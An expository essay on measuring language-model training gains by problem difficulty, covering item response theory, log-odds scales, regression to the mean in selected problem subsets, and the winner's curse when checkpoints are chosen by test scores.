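
People or language models can rate the difficulty of problems directly. *OJBench* (2025), a set of contest programming problems, takes some of its ratings from votes by contestants who solved the problem. Contestants who failed don't vote, so the hardest problems probably look easier than they are. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) averages three ratings from GPT-4.1 for each mathematics problem. Both kinds of rating measure how hard a problem looks, which may differ from how hard it is for the model in training.

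Contest records of who solved each problem can replace opinions about its difficulty. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, rates contestants and problems on a common scale, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls problems rated up to 2,000 easy, those up to 3,000 medium and the rest hard. These ratings describe difficulty for people, and different things are hard for models. OpenAI's o4-mini-high performed like a contestant rated about 2,500 on problems that need a segment tree (a standard data structure), but like one rated about 1,500 on interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge. Two problems in the same tier can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for this model.

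Another model's solve rates better reflect what a model finds hard. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempt each training problem 32 times. They called a problem easy if the model solved it in 81–91% of attempts, medium at 41–59% and hard at 5–16%. Because of the gaps between these ranges, a problem is unlikely to move from one group to another by chance. But a problem that is easy for a 120-billion-parameter model may be hard for the 8-billion-parameter model they trained.

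The base model's own solve rate is the most relevant measure of difficulty, because it determines how often training finds a correct answer to reward. It is also the riskiest for measuring gains, because some problems land in the hard group through bad luck and score better in the next test without any training.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, does without groups. It gives each model an ability a and each problem a difficulty b, and estimates them from the record of successes and failures. In its simplest form,

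probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Codeforces ratings use the same curve on a different scale, where one unit of ability equals about 174 rating points. Zheng and colleagues used the problems' contest ratings as their difficulties and estimated only the models' abilities. Accounting for difficulty in this way can reverse a conclusion drawn from solve rates. O4-mini-high solved 75% of problems that use two pointers (a way of scanning a list from two positions) and 37% of segment-tree problems. But the segment-tree problems were much harder, with an average rating of 2,629 against 1,777 for two pointers. After adjusting for difficulty, the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2,495) than on two pointers (1,923).

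The method assumes that a problem is equally hard for all solvers of the same ability. This assumption can fail badly when difficulty ratings based on human performance are used to measure models, as the contrast between segment trees and interactive problems shows.

### How the mix of problems sets the headline

The overall gain is the sum, over the difficulty groups, of each group's share of the test multiplied by its gain:

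overall gain = Σ (share of group × gain in group)

Suppose a test has 100 problems, and two methods of training start from the same base model.

| Group | Problems | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 60% | 85% | 70% |
| Medium | 40 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Hard | 20 | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| All | 100 | 37% | 47% | 47% |

Models A and B both gain 10 points overall. Model A gains 25 points on the easy problems, which make up 40% of the total, and nothing on the rest (0.4 × 25 = 10). Model B gains 10 points in every difficulty group.

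On a test with 10 easy, 30 medium and 60 hard problems, Model A would gain only 2.5 points, while Model B would still gain 10. On a test with 80 easy problems, Model A would gain 20 points, twice as much as Model B. A developer could therefore determine which model appears to improve more by choosing the mix of problems.

The mix of difficulties also matters when the before and after scores come from different versions of a benchmark. The base model scores 37% on the first mix and 18% on the one with 60 hard problems. If a new version adds harder problems, a model can improve in every difficulty group and still score lower overall.

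### Floors and ceilings

A difficulty group's gain in percentage points also depends on its starting solve rate. A model that solves 95% of the easy problems can gain at most 5 points on them. On the hardest problems, a large improvement can leave the solve rate close to zero.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success p/(1 − p), put these changes on a common scale. A one-unit rise multiplies the odds by 2.72, whatever the starting point. In item response theory, raising a model's ability by one unit raises its log-odds of success on every problem by one.

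| Solve rate before | After a rise of one unit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 80% | 92% | 12 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

If training improves a model equally on all problems, as measured in log-odds, the gains in percentage points will be largest on problems of medium difficulty. A report that training "mainly helps with medium problems" may therefore describe uniform improvement. Equal gains in points across difficulty levels need explaining, because they reflect unequal improvement. Model B gained 10 points on both hard and easy problems, but its log-odds rose by 1.2 on the hard problems (from 5% to 15%) and by only 0.4 on the easy ones.

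*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this changes the interpretation of AIME 2024 results. It divided the contest's 30 problems into four difficulty tiers and tested each model eight times per problem. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with two published models that other groups fine-tuned from it on worked answers. The fourth column gives the calculated effect of a uniform four-unit rise on the starting model.

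| Tier | Problems | Starting model | Uniform rise of 4 units | 1,000 worked answers | 1 million worked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 71.9% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 10 | 13.8% | 90% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Hard | 12 | 1.0% | 36% | 31.3% | 64.6% |
| Extremely hard | 4 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues describe a sudden jump on the medium problems and a more gradual climb on the hard ones, and they look for a different cause for each. A uniform rise of four units in log-odds reproduces both patterns. A uniform rise also roughly fits the next step, from 1,000 worked answers to a million, which added 33 points on the hard problems and only 6 on the medium ones but raised their log-odds by 1.4 and 1.3. The match is rough because the starting model's 1.0% on hard problems is one correct answer in 96, and because problems within a tier vary in difficulty. Still, these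 results give no reason to think training favoured either tier.

Another weakness is that Sun and colleagues defined the tiers by the scores of models they were comparing. A problem counted as medium if lightly fine-tuned models solved it more than half the time, and as extremely hard if every kind of model scored below 10%. The high scores on medium problems and the low scores on extremely hard ones therefore follow partly from the definitions.

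The case studies are better evidence of a real obstacle. On a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, DeepSeek-R1 kept applying the same counting formula, although it is simpler to go through the cases by number of blue corners. The obstacle wasn't absolute, however, since a model that could run Python got 25% of its answers right in the top difficulty tier.

### Training on easy, medium or hard problems

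Uniform improvement can't lower any difficulty group's score. A gain in one group alongside a loss in another is therefore much stronger evidence than two gains of different sizes that training has favoured certain problems.

Sancaktar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on programming problems written by a language model. It did about as well on LiveCodeBench as a copy trained on real contest problems, but most of the gain came from the easy problems, and the score on the medium ones fell. They attribute this to a training pool dominated by easy problems, since they had kept every problem with a solve rate between 1% and 97%.

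They then trained separate copies on 3,036 problems of a single difficulty, with three runs of each.

- Training on easy problems brought the fastest early gains.
- Training on medium problems took a little longer but did as well or better overall, and gave higher scores on LiveCodeBench's medium and hard problems.
- Training on hard problems was much slower and did worse on LiveCodeBench, though the model remained competitive on mathematics.

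The last result depends on which model is being trained. Training sampled eight answers per problem, so a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would get a correct answer in only 8% of those sets of eight. A stronger model would have more correct answers to learn from on the same hard problems. The experiment supports training on problems that are moderately difficult for the model being trained, but it doesn't support one fixed level of difficulty for all models.

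When Sancaktar and colleagues mixed the groups by drawing evenly from a larger pool, the easy problems still drove most of the improvement. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave better results on LiveCodeBench's medium group, but progress on the medium and hard groups stalled once the easier problems dominated.

In the SPARKLE project, Wang and colleagues tried to make hard mathematics problems more useful for training. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 40,000 problems of all kinds, then collected 5,700 that the improved model had failed 20 times in a row. In a second stage, they trained one copy of the model on these hard problems alone, another on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and a third on the hard problems with up to a full worked solution supplied as a start. The tests run roughly from easiest to hardest.

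| Test | Base model | First stage | Then hard only | Then mixed | Then hard with partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.5 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| MATH-500 | 44.0 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 71.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 39.1 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 40.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 50.4 |

The largest gain in the first stage was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where the score rose by 49 points. Much of that gain probably came from giving answers in a format the grader could read, as with the smaller Qwen model that Zuo and colleagues trained, because the base model had scored no better on GSM8K than on AMC 2023, a much harder high-school contest. A breakdown by difficulty helps catch this, since format errors can lower scores on easy problems as much as on hard ones.

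In the second stage, plain training on hard problems slightly raised scores on the two easiest tests and lowered them on the other three. The largest drop was 5 points on AIME 2024, but the 1.7-point drop on OlympiadBench is better evidence because that test has 675 problems and AIME has only 30. If the variance of a single answer averages about 0.1, sampling alone gives the change a standard error of about 0.6 points on OlympiadBench and 2.9 on AIME. The advantage of partial solutions over plain hard training is clearer still, at 2.7 points on OlympiadBench and 8.7 on AIME. These standard errors don't account for variation between training runs.

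Whether the mixed second stage helped depends on how the test scores are averaged. Wang and colleagues weight the five tests equally, so one AIME problem counts as much as 44 GSM8K problems. By that average, mixed training lowered the model's score by 1.9 points. If every problem counts equally, it raised the score by 0.3. Neither weighting is wrong, but they measure different things, and readers can't work out one average from the other alone.

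Wang and colleagues also gave the models the definitions and theorems that each problem required. This helped the trained models more as difficulty increased, and the researchers conclude that a lack of knowledge holds models back on hard problems. Part of this pattern must be a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 92% of GSM8K has little room to improve.

### Gains in speed

Code can be correct but slow, and a stricter speed requirement makes the same problem harder. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for speed as well as correctness. They counted a program as a success only if it was correct and its speed ranked high enough among human solutions to the same problem.

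Their results show how the choice of scale affects a comparison between difficulty levels. When a program had to rank in the faster half of human solutions, a 32-billion-parameter model succeeded 30.7% of the time with ordinary RLVR and 50.4% with the speed reward. When it had to rank in the fastest 30%, the rates were 13.7% and 30.9%. In percentage points, the gain was slightly larger on the looser standard (19.7 against 17.2). In relative terms, it was about twice as large on the stricter one (125% against 64%), though relative gains almost always look large when the starting rate is low. In log-odds, the gain was also larger on the stricter standard (1.0 against 0.8).

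On LiveCodeBench, the model's typical program was faster than that of a copy trained with ordinary RLVR in up to 83% of comparisons. The model found a better class of algorithm, one whose running time grows more slowly with input size, 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the fastest correct human submissions. These totals don't show which problems account for this gap. It may come mostly from harder problems, since easy ones often have one obvious efficient solution that leaves little room for improvement.

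### Where models stand on the hardest problems

In June 2025, the best model Zheng and colleagues tested, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The published percentages for the easy and medium tiers are all consistent with 71 problems in each tier. At that size, the medium score has a 95% interval of about 42% to 65%.

The zero on hard problems attracted the most attention, but a floor effect would also produce it. According to the rating formula, a contestant with the model's overall rating of 2,116 solves a problem rated 3,200 about once in 500 attempts. The medium-tier score suggests a higher ability, around 2,540 if the problems were spread evenly across the tier, but a contestant at that level would still solve only about 2% of problems rated 3,200. A model could therefore improve a great deal on hard problems and still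 score zero.

The score has since changed. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects published results, lists ratings of 2,176 for GPT-5, 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with the last rating would be expected to solve about one in seven problems rated 3,200. The test conditions behind such ratings need checking, because Zheng and colleagues raised the rating of another version of o4-mini from 1,793 to 2,334 just by allowing ten attempts per problem.

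Models now outscore the best humans in some of the hardest coding contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. The top human scored 498.27.

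Training accounts for only part of that kind of result. On the 2025 problems, a smaller Nemotron model scored 130 points before the specialised training and 291 afterwards. It reached 468 when it could also generate many solutions, test them and refine the best. The contest score measures the whole system, so a claim about training should rest on the rise from 130 to 291.

Older tests have the opposite problem, because top models already solve most of the questions. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard*, now archived, the top eleven models score between 87.8% and 90.5%. In log-odds, that 2.7-point spread is as large as a spread of about 7 points near 50%, so the models may differ more than their scores suggest. Some of the remaining failures may also come from faulty problems, which no improvement in the model would fix. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists LiveCodeBench,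 AIME 2025 and MATH-500 as legacy evaluations. A frontier model's gain on any of them now comes from the small group of problems that remained unsolved, even when the report gives only the total score.

### What a breakdown should report

A useful breakdown gives the number of problems in each difficulty group and the scores before and after training. If only the gains are reported, a reader can't tell a floor effect from a failure to learn, or convert the results to log-odds.

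Each group also needs its own confidence interval, because splitting a test makes each estimate less certain. Suppose a test is split into equal halves, easy and hard, with similar noise in each. The difference between their gains has twice the standard error of the overall gain, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many problems. If 196 problems are enough to detect an overall gain of 5 points, it takes 784 to detect that the hard half gained 5 points more than the easy half. Most claims that training helped one group more than another are based on far fewer problems.

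When developers can run only part of a test, they can keep the mix of difficulty steady by sampling within groups of tasks of similar difficulty. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with coding agents, grouping tasks by whether earlier runs had solved them. The typical error was 31–51% lower than with random subsets. But with 5–10% of the tasks, the worst error over all runs was still as much as 14 points for a typical subset and 35 for the unluckiest one. Matching the mix of difficulty doesn't remove the error that comes from which tasks happen to be chosen.

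Evaluators should also set the difficulty groups before training starts, using contest results, another model or a separate set of answers from the base model. If they set the boundaries afterwards, they can change which group appears to have improved by moving a few borderline problems. Sun and colleagues' top tier has four problems, so moving one could change its score by as much as 25 points.

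## Gains measured on selected problems and selected checkpoints

If evaluators sort problems by difficulty using the base model's results, luck affects the sorting, so an unchanged model will seem to improve on the hard problems and get worse on the easy ones on a retest. Choosing the best of several checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) causes a similar error, because the highest score is usually partly due to good luck. Both errors arise because evaluators use the same noisy result to choose something and to measure it.

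### Regression to the mean

Suppose the solve rates in a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model gives eight answers to each problem. It fails all eight with probability (1 − p)^8, where p is the solve rate. To get the average solve rate of the problems it fails, weight each p by this probability:

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)^8 dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^8 dp = (1/90) / (1/9) = 1/10

The problems that the model failed eight times out of eight therefore have an average solve rate of 10%. If someone calls them "unsolvable" and tests the same model on them again, the model will appear to have gained 10 points. In general, problems with c correct answers out of n have an average solve rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2).

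| Correct answers out of 8 | Measured solve rate | Average true solve rate | Apparent change in an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | +10 points |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | +5 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 75% | 70% | −5 |
| 8 | 100% | 90% | −10 |

These changes cancel out over the whole test, so only results for a subset are misleading. Sampling more answers reduces the error. The never-solved group has an average solve rate of 5.6% with 16 answers per problem and 0.8% with 128.

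The effect is also smaller when most problems are either very easy or nearly impossible for the model, because few failures are then due to bad luck. Many real tests are like this. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The model got 906 wrong every time and 524 right every time.

Cacioli then compared Llama 3 with its successor, Llama 3.1, and counted a question as changed if its solve rate moved by more than measurement error would explain. Among the questions that Llama 3 had rarely answered correctly, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it had nearly always answered correctly, 105 got worse and none improved. The comparison left out questions on which both versions scored zero. This exclusion alone makes the first group look better than it should, because every remaining question on which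 Llama 3 scored zero had to show an improvement.

Half of the changed questions moved by at least 50 points, which is too much for luck alone, so the two models must differ in which questions they find easy. These real differences produce the same pattern as luck. If someone picks questions because one model does badly on them, most other models of similar strength will do better on them, and testing the first model again won't remove that advantage. Training that makes a model better at some problems and worse at as many others will therefore look like a success on the hard group. The losses on the easy group show that the model hasn't improved overall.

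Regression to the mean also can't explain differences between subjects. Llama 3.1 did worse on physics and better on law, economics and psychology, which suggests that the new version had different strengths.

### A gain in the hardest group

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, report a result that regression to the mean could produce. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of K2-Think, an open reasoning model, to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They tested each version before and after training on 156 held-out problems, with ten answers per problem. When they grouped the problems by initial pass rate, the "very hard" group (below 20%) had improved most, while the "easy" group (80% or more) had barely changed.

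The groups don't appear to have a separate baseline. The paper reports a total of 1,560 answers per model before training, exactly ten for each of the 156 problems, and doesn't describe retesting the untrained models. The same ten answers must therefore have determined both a problem's group and the starting score used to calculate its gain.

If true solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, problems with zero or one success in ten would have a measured average of 5% but a true average of 12.5%. A copy of the model with no further training would therefore appear to gain 7.5 points in this hardest group. That would be more than the real improvement on the whole test, which was 7.3 points for one model and 6.0 for the other.

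The false gain was probably much smaller here. One of the models passed 64.5% of attempts before training but never solved 34 of the 156 problems, so its solve rates on most problems must have been close to 0 or 1. A beta distribution fitted to those two figures gives a false gain of about 2 points in the hardest group. That group's measured gain was at least 6 points, because it improved the most and so must have gained at least the overall average. The finding probably still holds, but its size is uncertain. A second set of ten answers from the untrained models would have settled the question.

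The gain is harder to interpret. Scores on the easy group had little room to improve. For the model that started at 64.5%, the share of answers that failed before the circuit could be simulated fell from 22.3% to 11.6%, so part of the gain came from learning to write valid Verilog. Some "very hard" problems may have been hard mainly because the answers had to be in Verilog.

Liu and colleagues also describe the problems the model never solved as a ceiling that reinforcement learning cannot break, but a model that fails a problem ten times could still have a solve rate of up to 26% on it.

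*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) used more answers per problem and found a different pattern. It sorted mathematics problems by how often two small Qwen2.5 models solved them. One group covered problems with 65 to 128 successes, so each problem must have had at least 128 attempts, enough to make regression to the mean negligible. RLVR brought large gains in the middle groups and almost none on problems with zero to four successes. This is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning generally helps most with the hardest problems. It doesn't refute the hardware result, because the models and tasks were different, and even a uniform improvement in log-odds would raise success rates most in the middle groups.

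### How training selects its own problems

Developers rarely train on a random sample of problems. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) filtered their pool of candidate problems twice. First, a weak model attempted every problem, and they removed those it solved too often. Then the model they were about to train attempted the rest, and they kept only those it solved sometimes but not too often. This filtering makes training efficient, but the success rates recorded during it make a poor baseline.

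Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the filter drops any problem the model fails in all 16 attempts. The problem has a 56% chance of staying in the pool. If it stays, its measured solve rate averages 8.9%, because the filter has removed the runs with no successes. If the developers test the unchanged model again, it will seem to have lost nearly 4 points on such problems.

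Selecting problems of middling difficulty can bias the measured gain in either direction, because solve rates on those problems move back towards the collection's average when the model is retested. For example, a hard collection might have an average solve rate of 20%, with most problems near zero and few easy ones (the solve rate p has density 4(1 − p)³). If developers keep the problems that the model solves two to six times out of eight, the measured average on them is 39% but the true average is 32%. A real gain of 7 points would then look like no gain. In an easy collection, solve rates shift upwards instead. Xu and colleagues measured a mean solve rate of 52.2% when they selected their half-solved problems and 55.2% when they retested the same model on them.

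Choosing problems because a model failed them, as in MATH-Beyond, also collects broken problems. OpenAI's audit found many of these among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 struggled with.

Some developers re-sort problems by difficulty during training. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that a pass rate from 8 or 16 answers can fluctuate substantially between training passes even if the model stays the same, so it judges difficulty by a running average of earlier pass rates. This makes the sorting steadier, but the average lags behind a model that is improving quickly.

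When the problem pool changes, the success rate in training depends on the pool as well as the model. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of its attempts on a pool of 100 problems, and one round of training raises this to 70%. The developers then remove 40 problems that the model now always solves and add 40 new ones that it solves 40% of the time. The 60 remaining old problems contribute 30 expected solutions and the new ones 16, so the success rate falls to 46%, which is lower than before training even though the model has improved.

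Fang and colleagues add steps from the correct solution to their harder problems as hints, then gradually remove them, so the same problem gets harder as the model gets better. They test the model without hints, on separate benchmarks. Developers can track progress during training in a similar way by setting aside a fixed sample of the original problems and testing every version of the model on it.

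### Practice aimed at weaknesses

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, went further than filtering and wrote new problems targeting a model's weaknesses. They first trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on an ordinary pool of problems and recorded each problem's success rate on every pass through the pool. A problem counted as a weakness if its success rate never reached 50% and trended downward.

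The second condition partly selects problems that had bad luck. If a problem's true solve rate stays at 30%, its measured trend will still be downward about half the time, and when it is, the last few results will tend to be below 30%. Some of these weaknesses would have seemed to improve even without special practice.

Another model extracted the concepts involved in each failed problem, such as properties of equilateral triangles. It then combined concepts from the same branch of mathematics into new problems, with each branch's share proportional to its failure rate. Three branches with failure rates of 30%, 20% and 10% would get a half, a third and a sixth of the new problems. A reasoning model supplied the reference answers. Liang and colleagues kept problems on which at least half of the reasoning model's attempts agreed and which the model in training solved at a moderate rate, for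 example 25–75% of the time. They generated 40,000 problems for each model and continued training on the old and new problems together.

To test whether this fixed the weaknesses, they compared the result with a copy that had continued training on the original problems alone. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the new problems solved up to 20% more of the previously failed problems in intermediate algebra, and 5% more in geometry and precalculus. Because both copies were tested on the same selected problems, any rebound from bad luck should have raised their scores equally. The comparison favoured the copy trained only on the original problems, since it had trained on each of them four times as often.

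But these were training problems, and the targeted practice resembled them. The more important results are on eight separate benchmarks, where Liang and colleagues again compared the two kinds of continued training. Their headline averages use a single answer to each AIME problem. They also published AIME scores averaged over 32 answers, and using those scores instead changes some of the results considerably.

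| Model | Average gain, one answer per AIME problem | Average gain, 32 answers per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 billion | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32 billion | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Most of the drop for the largest model comes from AIME 2025. The copy trained on the original problems solved only 2 of the 30 contest problems (6.7%) with one attempt at each, but averaged 24.6% over 32 attempts. The apparent gain of 33.3 points on that contest was really about 7. The corrected averages are still decent evidence that the new problems helped, since scores on the larger benchmarks also improved.

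More practice of any kind might have done the same, so Liang and colleagues tested the value of targeting separately. They added 40,000 existing problems to the 7-billion-parameter model's pool, chosen either at random or for their similarity to problems it had failed. The targeted problems led to better benchmark scores, but training success rose faster with the random ones because the model quickly learned to solve them every time. Easy synthetic problems similarly brought quick early gains that soon stopped, while harder ones brought slower but longer-lasting improvement on the benchmarks.

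Targeted practice can also weaken other abilities. In one variant, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote and answered its own practice problems. Its average over the eight benchmarks was 1.2 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its single-attempt AIME scores were the same. But over 32 attempts, it scored 1.8 points lower on AIME 2024 and 4.5 points lower on AIME 2025. Using those scores in the average reduces the gain to 0.4 points. Anyone who reports a gain in a targeted category should therefore also report results for the categories that training did not target.

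The choice of category can create a false gain too. Suppose a test has ten categories of 40 problems, and a model has a solve rate of 50% on every problem. With one answer per problem, each category's score has a standard error of 7.9 points, and the lowest of the ten scores will be about 12 points too low on average. If developers pick that category as the model's weakness and test it again, they will see an average gain of about 12 points without any training.

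### Choosing the best checkpoint

Choosing the highest of several scores causes an error in the other direction, called the winner's curse. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints on 500 problems, sampling one answer per problem, and each checkpoint has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will overstate that checkpoint's solve rate by about 4 points on average. The table shows the expected overstatement for other cases.

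| Checkpoints compared | 500 problems | 30 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 5 points |
| 4 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 23 |

Repeated runs show how much selection can inflate scores on a small test. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists 28 repeated evaluations on AIME 2024, with scores between 60.0% and 80.0% and an average of 70.7%. On AIME 2025, the best of the 28 was 70.0% and the average was 56.5%. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the score by 9.3 points on AIME 2024 and 13.5 points on AIME 2025.

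The same error could explain why some of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested improved on AIME 2024 but showed no clear improvement on AIME 2025. If the developers chose their final checkpoints by AIME 2024 scores, part of the gain would have been luck, which doesn't carry over to a new contest.

Checkpoints usually differ in quality, so choosing the best-scoring one is still worthwhile. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the real advantage from the luck. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is κ√(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, e is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (1.87 for 20). A share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck.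 If the true quality of 20 checkpoints has a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has one of 2.2 points, the winner appears to lead by 5.6 points, of which about 2.5 are real and 3.1 are luck.

Hu and Tang tested this on models that improve their own instructions without changing their weights. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, tested them on a fixed set of problems and kept the best if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out problems. After up to 20 rounds with 16 selection problems, the score on those problems was 13 to 20 points above the held-out score. With 256 selection problems, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

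A loop can show steady progress on its selection problems without any real improvement. When a small current model started from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 selection problems showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Most new versions were worse than the one they were meant to replace, so those that seemed better had often scored higher only by chance.

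A larger selection set can also lead to better choices. On a question-classification task, the true gain of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 13.7 points with 16 selection problems to 24.2 with 256. More selection problems had no clear benefit on grade-school mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't help overall because they also rejected real improvements.

Trained checkpoints may differ more or less than rewritten instructions, so these figures don't transfer directly to training in rounds. But small selection sets are used there too. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which AI agents train other models, instructs its agents to compare checkpoints on at least 32 problems or 5% of the benchmark, whichever is larger. If four checkpoints each had a true solve rate of 0.5, the highest of their scores on 32 problems would be 9 points too high on average.

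Developers can avoid inflating the test score by choosing checkpoints using problems outside the test set. *AIPO* (2026) sets aside part of its training collection for validation, tests each method on it every 10 steps for 200 steps, and picks the checkpoint with the best result. The best of the 20 validation scores is probably too high, but the choice doesn't inflate the test score because it didn't depend on test results.

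Selecting a checkpoint by its validation score can still give the wrong one. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several selection rules on three small models and four mathematics tests. Among the selected checkpoints, the one with the highest validation reward was not the best in any of the 12 model-test pairs, and the last checkpoint was the best in two. The paper's proposed rule did better, but its advantage on AMC 2023 was only 2.5 to 5 points, or one or two problems out of 40, so the count of wins is also noisy.

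### Correcting the winner's score

If developers have no spare test, they can choose and measure on different parts of the same one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a version of this called SIREN, for searches over prompts and other settings:

1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a set of problems that the search did not use and split it randomly in half.
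3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Score them on the second half, and calculate the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new random splits (ten in their experiments) and average the results.

The confidence interval comes from randomly reweighting the problems 2,000 times. Each problem's influence includes its effect on the candidates' weights, so the interval also reflects uncertainty about which candidate to choose.

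The experiments used mathematics and law questions, 11 open models and two search methods. The best candidate's score on the full set of problems was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value.

Most of that gap comes from SIREN's very even weighting, not the winner's curse. With the standard settings, two candidates that score 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average. A developer who deploys the best candidate should expect to do better than that. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler method that picks a single winner on one half of the problems and scores it on the other, again averaged over ten splits. Its results were only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best candidate's score on the full set. That difference is a better estimate of how much luck inflated the winner's score, though probably slightly too high, because choosing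 on half the problems leads to slightly worse choices.

The simpler method estimates the more useful quantity for someone who will deploy one checkpoint. It is weaker when checkpoints nearly tie, because a small change in the problems can change the winner. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, and 93.7–96.0% of the time with gradual weights.

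### What happened when researchers reused test sets

Machine-learning researchers worried about reused tests long before language models. If hundreds of teams tune their models to the same test, the winning scores may come partly from the test's peculiarities. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed a reusable holdout, which researchers can consult only through an algorithm that compares a measurement on the training data with the same measurement on the holdout. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

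The protection is limited because, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out, the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The Ladder, a simpler method that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards, publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best, so teams can't learn from tiny changes in score.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues ran the best-known check of the damage from reusing a test set. They built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. This suggests that years of reuse had not mainly rewarded lucky models, which should have lost their lead on the new photographs.

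Part of the drop in scores came from an error in how the new photographs were selected. To make the new set as difficult as the old one, the researchers matched photographs by how often people agreed with their labels. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) showed that this agreement rate was noisy because only a limited number of people had judged each photograph. The new candidates were less clear on average than the old photographs, so those with high measured rates had often scored above their true rates by chance. This made the new test harder than intended. Correcting for the error left 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

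Reusing ImageNet's test set did less harm than many had feared, partly because the set is so large. With 50,000 photographs, the best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score only about 0.7 points above its true accuracy, even if each model had a 50% chance of classifying each photograph correctly. On a 30-problem contest, the same selection would inflate the score by about 30 points, so the ImageNet result doesn't justify choosing checkpoints by their AIME scores.

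### How to measure after selecting

The most reliable remedy is to use one set of samples for selection and another for measurement. Liu and colleagues could have divided the ten answers per problem into two sets of five, which wouldn't have required generating more answers. They could have sorted the problems by the first set and calculated the baseline from the second, then swapped the sets and averaged the results. Five answers sort problems less accurately than ten, so the groups would be less distinct, but bad luck in one set wouldn't carry over into the other.

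Another model's results can also be used to sort problems by difficulty. *ReverseMath* (2026), which creates new mathematics problems by inverting old ones, rates each problem's difficulty for one family of models using only the results of other families, so a model's own mistakes can't make a problem look harder.

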